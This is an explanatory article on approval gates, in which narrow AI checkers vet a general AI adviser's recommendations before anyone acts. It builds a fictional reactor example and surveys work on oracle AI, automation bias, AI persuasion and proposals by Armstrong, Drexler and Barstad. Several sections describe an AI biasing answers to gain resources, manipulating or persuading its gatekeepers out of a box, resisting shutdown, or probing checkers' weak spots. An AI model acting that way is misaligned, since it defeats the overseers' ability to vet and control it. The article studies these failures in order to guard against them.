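# Using narrow AI systems to vet the advice of general AI systems before anyone acts on it

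## What does it mean for a general AI to advise and narrow AIs to approve?

When narrow AI systems vet a general AI's advice, the general AI can recommend actions but has no means of taking them, and the more limited systems must approve each recommendation before anyone carries it out. The hope is that people can use the advice of a system they do not fully trust, because the approval comes from systems they have better grounds to trust. No single paper founded the idea. It draws on research on oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) and on guardrails that have no goals, on safety engineering and computer proof checking, and on Eric Drexler's proposal in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* to give AI systems separate roles, as organisations do with people.

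"General" and "narrow" refer primarily to breadth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Chatbots built on large language models are a familiar example. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described narrow AI as trained for one specific task, with correspondingly limited knowledge. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that developers usually build such a system by collecting examples with known right answers and training the system to reproduce those answers, in the hope that it will also be right about new cases.

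The line between general and narrow AI is blurry. The 2025 safety report counted a system as general-purpose if it could do many distinct tasks within a single field, such as structural biology. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer a scale of generality to two categories. The first of their five levels, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), is a system that masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a system looks less general the more precisely its use is stated. For example, a language model sounds specialised when described as a program that predicts the next word of a text.

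### The four steps

First, a person brings a problem to the general-purpose AI, the *adviser*, and tells it whatever it needs to know about the situation.

The adviser then produces a recommendation, which needs a fixed form because free text is hard to judge. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, uses an "action record" that contains the proposed action and its exact parameters, the suspected fault, the evidence for it, the authority under which the action would be taken, the adviser's confidence, and how to reverse the action if it goes badly. The framework evaluates the action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can identify the right fault and still recommend a remedy that breaks a procedure or makes matters worse.

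Next, one or more *checkers* judge the recommendation. A checker compares it with a *specification*, the written statement of what counts as acceptable, and returns a verdict of approve, reject or cannot judge. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, requires that an unclear judgement and a failed call to the model remain different results. If software treats a missing verdict as approval, it will eventually let through a recommendation that no checker has approved. The verdicts go to the *approval gate*, which a recommendation must pass before it can lead to any action. In the framework of Misra and colleagues, a recommendation must pass every required check, and an excellent result on one cannot make up for failure on another. When a checker rejects a recommendation or cannot judge it, the gate may pass the case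 to a person or a stronger checker, which is called *escalation*.

Finally, a separate person or machine acts. Handschuh and colleagues give this job to a "host", a program that executes only what the rules admit. This separation is an old practice in computer security, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) reports broad consensus that an AI model should not authorise its own actions. But a separate executor is of little use if the action it executes can differ from the one that was approved. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) therefore ties each approval to the exact final action and cancels the approval if the action, policy, evidence or context changes. It also calls for a last check against current conditions at the moment the approval is used.

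### A reactor temperature

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated something close to this arrangement. A language model proposes changes to a chemical plant, a validator judges them, and a separate layer passes the accepted ones to the plant's controls. The simulated plant makes acetone and hydrogen from isopropanol in a heated reactor that normally runs at about 336 K (63 °C). The temperature target may be set between 325 and 340 K. At 348 K an interlock, an automatic protective device, cuts the heating and turns on emergency cooling. The example below uses these figures, but its events and three checkers are fictional.

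Suppose the catalyst has aged and the reactor converts less than its usual 70 per cent of the feed. The operator asks for help, and the adviser recommends raising the temperature target from 336 to 339 K, since the reaction runs faster at higher temperatures.

The first checker simulates the reactor's temperature. It copies the plant's current state into a model, applies the proposed change, and runs the model thirty minutes forward to see whether the reactor reaches the interlock at 348 K. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested their temperature controller, the reactor overshot its new target by about 6 per cent of the change and settled in roughly ten minutes. With the same overshoot, a rise of 3 K would peak near 339.2 K, almost nine degrees below the interlock, so the checker approves it.

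The second checker applies the plant's written safety limits. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002), a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator, requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure. The proposed target of 339 is between the plant's limits of 325 and 340, so this checker approves too. The third confirms that the operator on shift has the authority to change this target, and approves. With all three approvals, the gate opens and the control system receives the new target. If a pump had failed in the meantime, the approval would have lapsed and the heat simulation would have had to run again from the new state.

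Some weeks later conversion has slipped again, and the adviser recommends 344 K. The heat checker projects a peak of about 344.3 K, still below 348 K, so it approves. The limits checker rejects the recommendation because the range stops at 340 K. The authority checker also rejects it, because the operator may move the target within the range but may not change the range itself. Operating limits are part of a plant's written procedures, and OSHA requires the employer to address the technical basis for a change to those procedures, its effect on safety and who must authorise it before making the change. Either rejection would be enough to send the recommendation back for revision or up to a process engineer. Marking it as urgent would not help. Under the rules of Misra and colleagues, a system's authority can shrink during an incident, but a statement from the model that it needs more authority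 cannot expand it.

The limits checker stopped something that the heat checker had passed. The reverse can also happen because, as Vyas and Mercangöz warn, a plant may leave safe conditions on its way to a target inside the permitted range.

The rejection may have been wrong. If the reactor would have run well at 344 K, the gate has produced a *false alarm*, which means it has blocked a sound recommendation. If the first change, to 339 K, does damage because the simulation left something out, the gate has produced a *false approval*, which means it has let a harmful recommendation through. False alarms matter for safety too, because rejecting every doubtful recommendation can leave a failing plant without a correction it needs. Vyas and Mercangöz ran twenty scenarios in which equipment in the simulated plant failed, and without any intervention eighteen of them ended with the plant stopped.

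Someone has to decide in advance what happens if no proposal is approved. In most of the setups that Vyas and Mercangöz compared, the model gets up to four attempts, after which no new command is sent and the ordinary controllers carry on. Their simulation-based validator can also send the best available proposal, even if it would not fully restore the plant, provided the simulation predicts a better result than doing nothing. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design for the same kind of plant, which hands control to a safety fallback if no acceptable plan appears within a set time.

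### Four things "narrow" can mean

"Narrow" can refer to at least four different limits on a checker, and each gives a different reason to trust it. We can therefore infer little about a checker's safety from the word "narrow" until someone specifies the limit.

The heat simulator is narrow in subject. It models temperatures and flows, and knows nothing about people, passwords or markets. This limited knowledge is what makes it safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that systems confined to one domain are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control, provided the domain isn't something like persuasion or hacking. A narrow system can still be extremely skilled. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in one of the highest classes of performance. But the essay *Keep The Future Human* notes that even superhuman narrow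 systems may have weaknesses in unusual cases, which an adversary could exploit.

The limits checker is also narrow in ability, since it only compares two numbers. An engineer can read every rule it contains and run it again on the same input with the same result, and nobody need worry that it is planning anything. This predictability is valuable, but it extends only to how the checker applies its rules. Misra and colleagues note that their checks are reproducible, but that the engineering judgements behind them are still made by people and can be incomplete or wrong. If the plant's table of limits has a misprint, the checker will enforce the wrong limit every time.

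A checker may also be narrow only in its permitted output. The system behind the verdict can be a large general-purpose model, as long as it can output only yes, no or cannot judge. This limits the harm it can do, because even when it is wrong it cannot persuade an operator with arguments or send the plant an instruction of its own. In practice designers tend to allow more output. One of the validators in *OperAItor* is a second call to the same language model that made the proposal, and besides its verdict it returns a confidence level, a reason, a list of risks and a suggestion. An adviser can hardly improve a proposal without learning what was wrong with it, but these additions make the checker's output less narrow. Restricting the output also does not make the verdict independent of the advice. Vyas and Mercangöz note that using the same model family twice may lead to *correlated errors*,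 mistakes that several checkers, or here the proposer and its checker, make on the same cases.

A checker might also be called narrow because it has no goals of its own, and so no stake in what follows from its verdict and no motive to distort it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives this property more weight than limited subject matter. It argues that narrow systems that seek to preserve themselves could still collude by pooling complementary skills, and that the safest form of AI is therefore not an agent at all. But the non-agentic AI it envisages has very broad knowledge, so calling such a checker "narrow" stretches the word.

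### Other safeguards that look similar

Many AI products already ask for a person's approval before they act. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where, by default, an AI agent needs the user's approval to submit a job. The user is the only safeguard, since nothing else has checked the recommendation. According to the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI might have to teach the approver the relevant background, and even quiz them on it, for their approval to be meaningful.

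Google's data centres moved towards a gated arrangement. Operators at first carried out an AI system's cooling recommendations by hand, and according to the trade publication ITOps Times they found that this took too much effort and supervision. The automated version that DeepMind (2018) described checks each computed action against a list of safety constraints written by the operators, and the local control system verifies the instruction again when it arrives. That AI managed only cooling, so it was not a general adviser, but its actions passed through a similar gate. In a gated arrangement, people still pose the problem, may carry out the action, and receive the escalated cases.

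Safety training changes what the adviser tends to recommend, whereas a gate leaves the adviser unchanged and restricts what its recommendations can bring about. Misra and colleagues describe a growing body of work on putting an enforcement layer around an AI agent instead of relying only on the model's alignment, or how well its training has fitted it to people's intentions. The two approaches work well together because a better-trained adviser sends fewer bad recommendations to the gate. The gate's advantage is that it can stop a bad recommendation even if nobody knows whether it came from a mistake, a gap in training or something worse.

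An audit may show why the reactor overheated and lead to a better specification, but it comes too late to prevent the overheating. Misra and colleagues therefore keep the audit record separate from the checks that decide whether an action may go ahead. The interlock at 348 K is separate from both. It responds to the temperature, whatever the cause, and the language model in *OperAItor* cannot switch it off. It would be sensible to keep a plant's interlocks however good the gate became.

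### What has to be true

The arrangement can work only if four assumptions hold.

- Recommendations can be checked, which means that harmful ones differ from sound ones in some way a checker can detect, and Handschuh and colleagues list "plausible but wrong" answers as a class that no inspection of the answer alone will reveal.
- Checkers are dependable, both singly and together, so that the case that defeats one of them does not usually defeat the rest.
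- The gate cannot be bypassed, whether through a technical loophole or through a person who reads the advice and acts on it without waiting.
- Checking is fast enough for the verdict to arrive while the recommendation is still of use, a condition that Vyas and Mercangöz set aside in their experiments by stopping the plant's clock while the model and its validators worked.

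## Why is an AI that only gives advice not safe by itself?

An AI's advice needs an approval gate because taking away the AI's power to act does not by itself make it safe. People have long hoped that it would. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this hope in *Thinking inside the box* in the form of an "oracle AI", which can affect the world only by answering questions. They worried that a system much more intelligent than people could have great power and flawed goals, a problem that had proved harder to solve than researchers expected.

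A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains the appeal of an AI that only answers questions. Libertarians, communists and environmentalists would want very different things from an AI that acts for itself, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately, so its builders could leave most questions about values open. The paper suggests precautions such as keeping the machine in a sealed box with no moving parts, restricting its output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", checking a random sample of its answers afterwards, and putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with each other. But the paper concludes that confinement alone would not make a superintelligent system safe, because its answers could still persuade the people outside.

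Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that this discussion assumed an agent trapped in a box. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he proposed a "tool AI" modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. An agent and a tool both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects and the alternatives that scored well. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first. But he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user, because it isn't instructed to maximise any particular reaction from them.

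*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that the plan may be beyond human comprehension, in which case its users still depend on the designers having made the system safe. The weak point seems to be the tool's summary, which has to leave out nearly all of a very long calculation. Some part of the program must choose what to include, and if it favours summaries that users find clear or convincing, the tool is maximising something after all, namely the user's reaction. Today's chatbots are closer to this than to Google Maps, since developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem. The AI is itself one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan that even a perfectly honest tool can find may be to put the tool in charge.

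*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs that only give advice will be less capable and less valuable than AIs that act. In reply, Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* defends advice-only AIs, or oracles, on political grounds. A rule that general AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to verify it, while any rule about how much an agent may do would be blurry. But this defence assumes that engineers can build oracles that answer honestly and without manipulation, which critics doubt. Byrnes added in 2022 that the post has errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking.

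### How advice does harm

The simplest way an AI that only gives advice can cause harm is by making a mistake. Suppose that conversion in a chemical reactor has fallen because a valve leaks, but the AI blames the catalyst and recommends heating the reactor. An operator who follows this advice leaves the leak unrepaired. This can happen even if the AI has no bad goals, and cutting it off from the controls doesn't help, because the operator acts on the mistake.

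Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more worrying case, in which an oracle shapes its answers to gain resources. Extra computing power would help it with almost any question, so an oracle built to be as accurate as possible in the long run might bias an answer today to get more computers from its owners, even if that makes the answer less accurate. An oracle built to answer as many questions as possible might steer people towards easy ones. These are thought experiments, but they show a difficulty for any gate that looks at one recommendation at a time, because a recommendation to buy a faster server looks ordinary.

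An answer can also influence the person who reads it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase that answer in a way that makes it come true. An alarming forecast of a bank run, for example, could cause one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recounts role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for keeping him in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. This was a small, informal test of one man's skill, but the gatekeepers knew he would try to persuade them.

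### Two safer oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to design oracles that would not manipulate anyone. They assumed a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release would earn it the highest possible reward.

Their *counterfactual oracle* predicts some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, by giving a number o. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" follows. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits three months, looks up the real price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is therefore

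R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. Since only unread answers can earn anything, the oracle does best by predicting what F will be if nobody reads the prediction. Manipulating a reader earns it nothing, provided it cannot manipulate the automatic scorer either.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, a company whose forecast is published earns 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts could have done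 better by announcing 10.5, a forecast that would be right only because people had heard it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

So the oracle's predictions may not be accurate once people hear them. This doesn't matter for warnings, because an operator who asks whether a pump will fail wants to know what will happen if nobody steps in, and hopes to prevent the failure. The restriction on questions is a bigger drawback. An automatic system must be able to score every answer, which rules out questions like "What should we do about the reactor?" because their answers contain no number to score. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. When an answer is erased, people also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then base its prediction on a world in which they read the second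 one's answer.

A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick from a list of answers that people draw up in advance, none of which could plausibly do harm just by being read. People act on the answer it picks and reward the oracle according to what happens. For example, it might pick the company on a list whose shares will do best over the next week, and receive a reward of 1 if that company comes top and 0 if it comes last. The reward must depend only on that one answer, because otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Using two oracles can create the same problem. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits) and people trust only 5-bit messages. They might ask each oracle for half the answer, but the halves may combine into a dangerous message unless people can verify the first half before asking for the second.

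An oracle limited to a fixed list of answers loses most of its usefulness as an adviser, because it can't suggest anything that nobody has thought of. Its answers can also still be self-fulfilling, since naming a share can push up its price. A fixed list suits a checker much better, because a checker needs only three possible answers. But a checker that judges each recommendation alone may still approve a series of recommendations that are harmful in combination.

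### When advice turns into orders

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that even an honest oracle with no wish to influence anyone may end up in charge, because people may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify its recommendations. Their example is APACHE, an expert system that gives medical advice to doctors. As doctors come to trust it, acting on its recommendations automatically may become normal practice. Challenging a recommendation then becomes harder, and eventually the system may in effect dictate clinical decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite no hospital where this had already happened.

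Sotala and Yampolskiy add that officials often follow procedures to the letter because this protects them from blame, and that obeying an AI would protect them even better. The operator of a chemical plant has the same incentive. If the plant stops after he follows the AI's advice, he can blame the AI, but if it stops after he overrides the advice, he has to explain himself. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that oracles could be a useful step towards safe AI but do not solve the problem, partly because their owners can easily turn them into agents and will often want to.

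### Why people alone should not do the vetting

The usual safeguard is a person who reads the advice and decides whether to act on it. Armstrong has also proposed a chain of AI overseers of increasing ability, with people at the bottom. How well human review works depends on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

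The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The product was fictional, though, and hospitals would probably not keep a real one that was wrong so often.

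*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CORA, a working system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA's answer and citations. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but they were not good at vetting it. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and that the doctors finished with the right answer in only 31 of these. They also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, their accuracy would have been 87.5 per cent.

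Doctors who had been right were more likely to give in to wrong advice from CORA when a citation seemed to support it. They kept their answers in 23 of 25 cases without such a citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one. This is worrying, although the numbers are small and the cases with a convincing citation may also have been harder.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect in pathology. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their minds to agree with the AI about a diagnostic threshold only 67 times. In 38 of those cases, or about 7 per cent of all assessments, they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse.

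However, one randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found little sign that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments in their clinical notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The result deserves weight because the trial studied real clinical work. But the analysis compared groups of notes, and an average can hide the occasional reversal that a gate has to catch.

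Design changes can help people vet advice, but they do not always work. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely on an AI less blindly if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The doctors who used CORA did decide first, but some still abandoned correct answers. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to verify than to work out alone, but they can also increase it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased advice. These results are a reason to help people with the vetting while keeping them involved in it.

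### Advisers that argue well

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied AI that, unlike these medical systems, was meant to persuade people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people shifted participants' opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

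In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

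These conversations were very different from decisions in a control room. The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy or a charity, while a plant engineer knows the subject and has instruments to consult. Knowledge helped a little: the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring for elections, but an engineer can approve a recommendation in a few minutes, long before the effect fades.

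### A checker that never reads the argument

A checker can work without reading the adviser's argument. The reactor's limits checker only compares two numbers, so eloquence can't change its result. The experiment with shorter messages suggests that limiting the adviser to shorter messages can alone provide some of this protection, though even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

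This defence works less well for checkers that read more than a number or two. AI systems appear to persuade people mainly through the claims they make, rather than through flattery or tone, so reducing their advice to a list of claims would not remove the danger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier research that similarly found that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model. The claims can be persuasive even when they are true. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's minds although 95.7 per cent of its claims scored above the threshold for accuracy. A checker that verified those claims one by one would have passed nearly all of them. Similarly, an adviser can give only accurate reasons for heating the reactor and leave out the leaking valve.

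Machine checkers may defer too much as well. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether a language model that audits software shows automation bias, relying too heavily on another program's assurances.

A checker's reliability therefore depends heavily on where it gets its facts. The heat simulator takes the plant's current state from the plant itself, so the adviser controls only the proposed temperature. If the simulator took the current state from the adviser's record instead, a mistaken or selective record could lead it to approve a dangerous change. Persuasive language can't sway a checker that has to weigh the diagnosis and evidence in the adviser's action record without its own measurements, but the checker can still be wrong because of what the adviser chose to include.

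Escalation also brings people back into the process, and some of the cases they see were too hard for the machines to verify. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI's output the harder it is to check independently.

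## Who has proposed separating advice from approval, and in what forms?

Since at least 2008, writers on AI safety have looked for ways to let machines do some of the vetting that people do badly. The main proposals all separate the system that produces a plan from whatever judges it, though none describes exactly an approval gate. They differ mostly over what would make the judge trustworthy.

### A ladder of trust

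Stuart Armstrong, who later helped design the counterfactual oracle, set out an early version in *Chaining God* (2008). He assumed that an AI able to improve itself would become far more intelligent than anyone can imagine, and he admitted that the idea of people guiding it seems ridiculous. He proposed putting a chain of other AIs between people and that system. People start with an AI only slightly more capable than themselves, which they can still understand and verify. Once they trust it, they use it to verify a somewhat more capable AI, and repeat the step until they reach the most capable one.

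Armstrong's proposal is meant to settle which moral system the top AI should follow. The AI works out what would probably happen under each candidate, and people decide whether they would accept the result. Armstrong thinks this suits human abilities, because people are very bad at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging consequences once they see them. Similarly, an operator in a chemical plant may not foresee that a higher temperature will trip the interlock, but he knows he doesn't want it to. This division of work succeeds only if the AI describes the consequences honestly, and the chain is meant to give people reason to believe that it does.

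For a seminar in Oxford, Armstrong described the chain as reducing the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trusting it. Establishing that trust is still much harder than what an approval gate requires, because each AI in the chain has to judge whether a more intelligent system is trustworthy, while the checkers in a gate only judge whether a particular recommendation, such as 339 K, is acceptable. But a working chain would give people reason to trust advice of every kind, including advice on matters for which nobody had written a specification.

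Sotala and Yampolskiy list several weaknesses that Armstrong acknowledged in the chain. Communication along it could break down. One system might misjudge the next because the next is smarter. People also need something trustworthy at the bottom of the chain, and building that is not necessarily easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy suspect that the chain replaces the original problem with a multi-system version that may be harder.

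Arithmetic supports their suspicion. A chain is sound only if every link is, so a chain of ten links, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being sound, is sound only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). But in a gate, a single checker that spots the problem is enough to stop a harmful recommendation.

The wiki entry *AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, sets out what Armstrong would do when a link fails. If any AI in the chain reports that it or another is untrustworthy, people should collect diagnostic information and start from scratch. They should also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but behaves badly. If it refuses to shut down and people can't force it to, they can only negotiate. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed". The procedure therefore deals reasonably well with failures that people can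 see, but it has no remedy for undetected failures, which need one most.

The chain would also be slow. Each AI can be only a little better than the one before it, because the earlier one has to understand it, and every restart begins with a system simple enough for people to understand. At some level an AI may report that the chain is holding it back too much. People must then accept either that limit or an AI they can't fully trust. Armstrong calls the procedure imperfect. He gave up on finding the ideal result and hoped for a very good one that didn't kill anyone.

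Other writers have suggested that AIs of roughly equal ability could watch one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute versions of this idea to J. Storrs Hall and to Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt. This arrangement avoids having to judge a more intelligent mind, and it may catch a single AI that goes wrong. It doesn't help if most of the AIs share a flaw, because the majority will see nothing to correct.

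### Dividing the work

Eric Drexler proposes making AI safe through the way its work is organised. In his 2019 report on *Comprehensive AI Services*, he argues that general ability could come from a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task, and questions the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can keep growing until it covers nearly everything people want done.

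In such a collection, one service can design something and a different one can test it. People set the goals, and models that predict human approval help guide the work. Each service is narrow, though it may be far better than any person at its task. The report also argues that designers can prevent several superintelligent systems from colluding, for example by giving them different knowledge and jobs.

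Large language models complicate this picture, because a single model can draft a plan, write the code for it and criticise both. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) takes these models into account and compares two ways of using advanced AI. In one, a single agent plans internally, perhaps in secret, and then carries out its plans. In the other, which Drexler calls an open agency, different systems propose, judge and act, much as different departments do in a company.

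Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) divides planning, evaluation and execution among different AI systems, and states that "choice is a human function". Suppose a company wants to build a factory. People describe the goal and the budget to several generative models, which write a variety of plans. Other systems compare and evaluate the plans, most of which are discarded, and help explain the options to people, who choose one. More specialised agents then carry out the plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results and suggest revisions.

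Since one system writes the plan and another carries it out, the plan has to be in a form the second system can use, so critics can read it too. Drexler warns that people may not always be able to understand such a plan, but he suggests that a badly explained one is a good candidate for rejection.

An open agency is close to the gated arrangement, but the AI critics in Drexler's design mainly help people choose among plans, and comparing plans produces a winner even if all of them are bad. If three models proposed reactor temperatures of 344, 346 and 350 K, critics that only ranked them might put 344 first. A checker that applied the plant's limit of 340 K would reject all three.

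Drexler also cautions that in an open agency, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Very capable models could fill any of the roles, including the critic's, and a single model could fill them all. *Role Architectures* argues that separate roles are still useful when one model can do everything, because they make the work easier to inspect and require few extra resources. Two roles may need only two different prompts, and an extra check uses computing time, whereas an organisation of people would have to pay another salary.

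Here "narrow" describes the job each model does. A model receives specified inputs, may take only specified actions, and normally starts each task with no memory of the last one. Drexler argues that these limits make safety much easier to achieve than for a public chatbot, which has to behave well whatever anyone types into it. He assumes that the models will usually do roughly what people want but will occasionally make serious mistakes. The aim is to keep the stakes of any one proposal or evaluation low enough that the rest of the system can absorb an error.

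Memory weakens this protection. Drexler accepts that some tasks need memory, such as building up a library of engineering designs, and he wants the stored information kept in a form people can audit, though he concedes that this may be difficult. Memory is a particular concern for a gate, because an adviser that remembered which recommendations had passed could gradually learn where its checkers were weak.

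One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* doubted that well-behaved parts would add up to a well-behaved whole. For instance, every part of an organisation has a reason to seek a larger budget, and this can pull the whole away from its purpose. Another commenter replied that an open agency could put each question to 10 or 20 models and keep a record of the answers. A model that gave a deceptive answer would disagree with the others, and people would eventually notice and stop using it. The commenter estimated that running the system this way would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware.

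This reply is convincing only if the other models get the answer right. If their errors are correlated, the record will show them agreeing on a wrong answer. The critic also asked what the scheme adds beyond giving an organisation AI tools. Drexler himself says that people often use AI this way already, and claims that the pattern will continue to work for larger tasks. The claim is plausible, but he supports it with arguments, not experiments. David Dalrymple's similarly named Open Agency Architecture is more demanding and would require mathematical proofs about a model of the world.

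### Building from small parts

The critic models Drexler proposes can be as large and opaque as the models they judge. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, Tor Barstad (2022) wanted an untrusted AI to write checkers that people could understand. Barstad, who has followed the subject as a hobby since 2009, imagines that someone has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least human ability across a very wide range of tasks. Its builders have confined it, know that it is extremely capable, and have no reason to trust it.

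The AGI's answers will look good whether or not they are good, because its developers will have adjusted it until people liked them. But Barstad points out that some answers are much harder to fake than others. For example, a false proof of a mathematical conjecture is far harder to pass off than bad advice. He would therefore ask the AGI mainly for things that are hard to fake, especially small, specialised programs that people can verify.

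To learn how a physical system will behave, people would ask the AGI to write a simulator, or even a program that writes simulators, instead of asking it for the answer directly. They would also ask it to make the code as easy to inspect as possible. They could then read the code and test its predictions against measurements they already had. They could also put the original question to a separate copy of the AGI that didn't know about the simulator, and compare the answers. Ideally, other AI systems, and human programmers where possible, would write the same program independently. Programs that passed these checks would help people verify more complicated ones, so they could gradually check more things.

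Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an earlier plan of this kind, Steve Omohundro's "safe-AI scaffolding", in which tightly constrained AI systems help develop verification methods and design more intelligent systems that are still safe.

In the reactor example, the plant's engineers could ask the adviser to write the heat simulator that will later judge its recommendations. This need not be circular, because the adviser has no further influence over the program once the engineers have tested it and frozen its code. But the testing is difficult. If the reactor has nearly always run at about 336 K, years of records will show that the simulator is accurate near 336 K but provide little evidence about its accuracy at 344 K, where a mistake would be more dangerous.

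Barstad would also limit how the AGI communicates. If it reviews a piece of code, it might only highlight suspicious lines or supply inputs that make the program misbehave, without explaining anything. In the essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary friend objects that a sample input can itself contain text, and that even pointing at things can mislead people, as it does in magic tricks. Barstad agrees that some risk remains. He suggests recording every change people make on the AGI's suggestion, and what the program would have produced without it.

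A broadly sympathetic reader replied that a superintelligent AI might find a flaw in the checking program that nobody else could see. Each check would therefore make harm less likely without ruling it out, though many checks might work well if combined in the right way. The reader also pointed out that correct specifications are hard to write, and that people can hardly leave this to an AI they don't trust. The second problem seems more serious, because Barstad's method makes it easier to verify that a program does what people asked for, but they still have to ask for the right thing. He doesn't claim to have a complete plan, and he would prefer the first superintelligent AI to be safe from the start.

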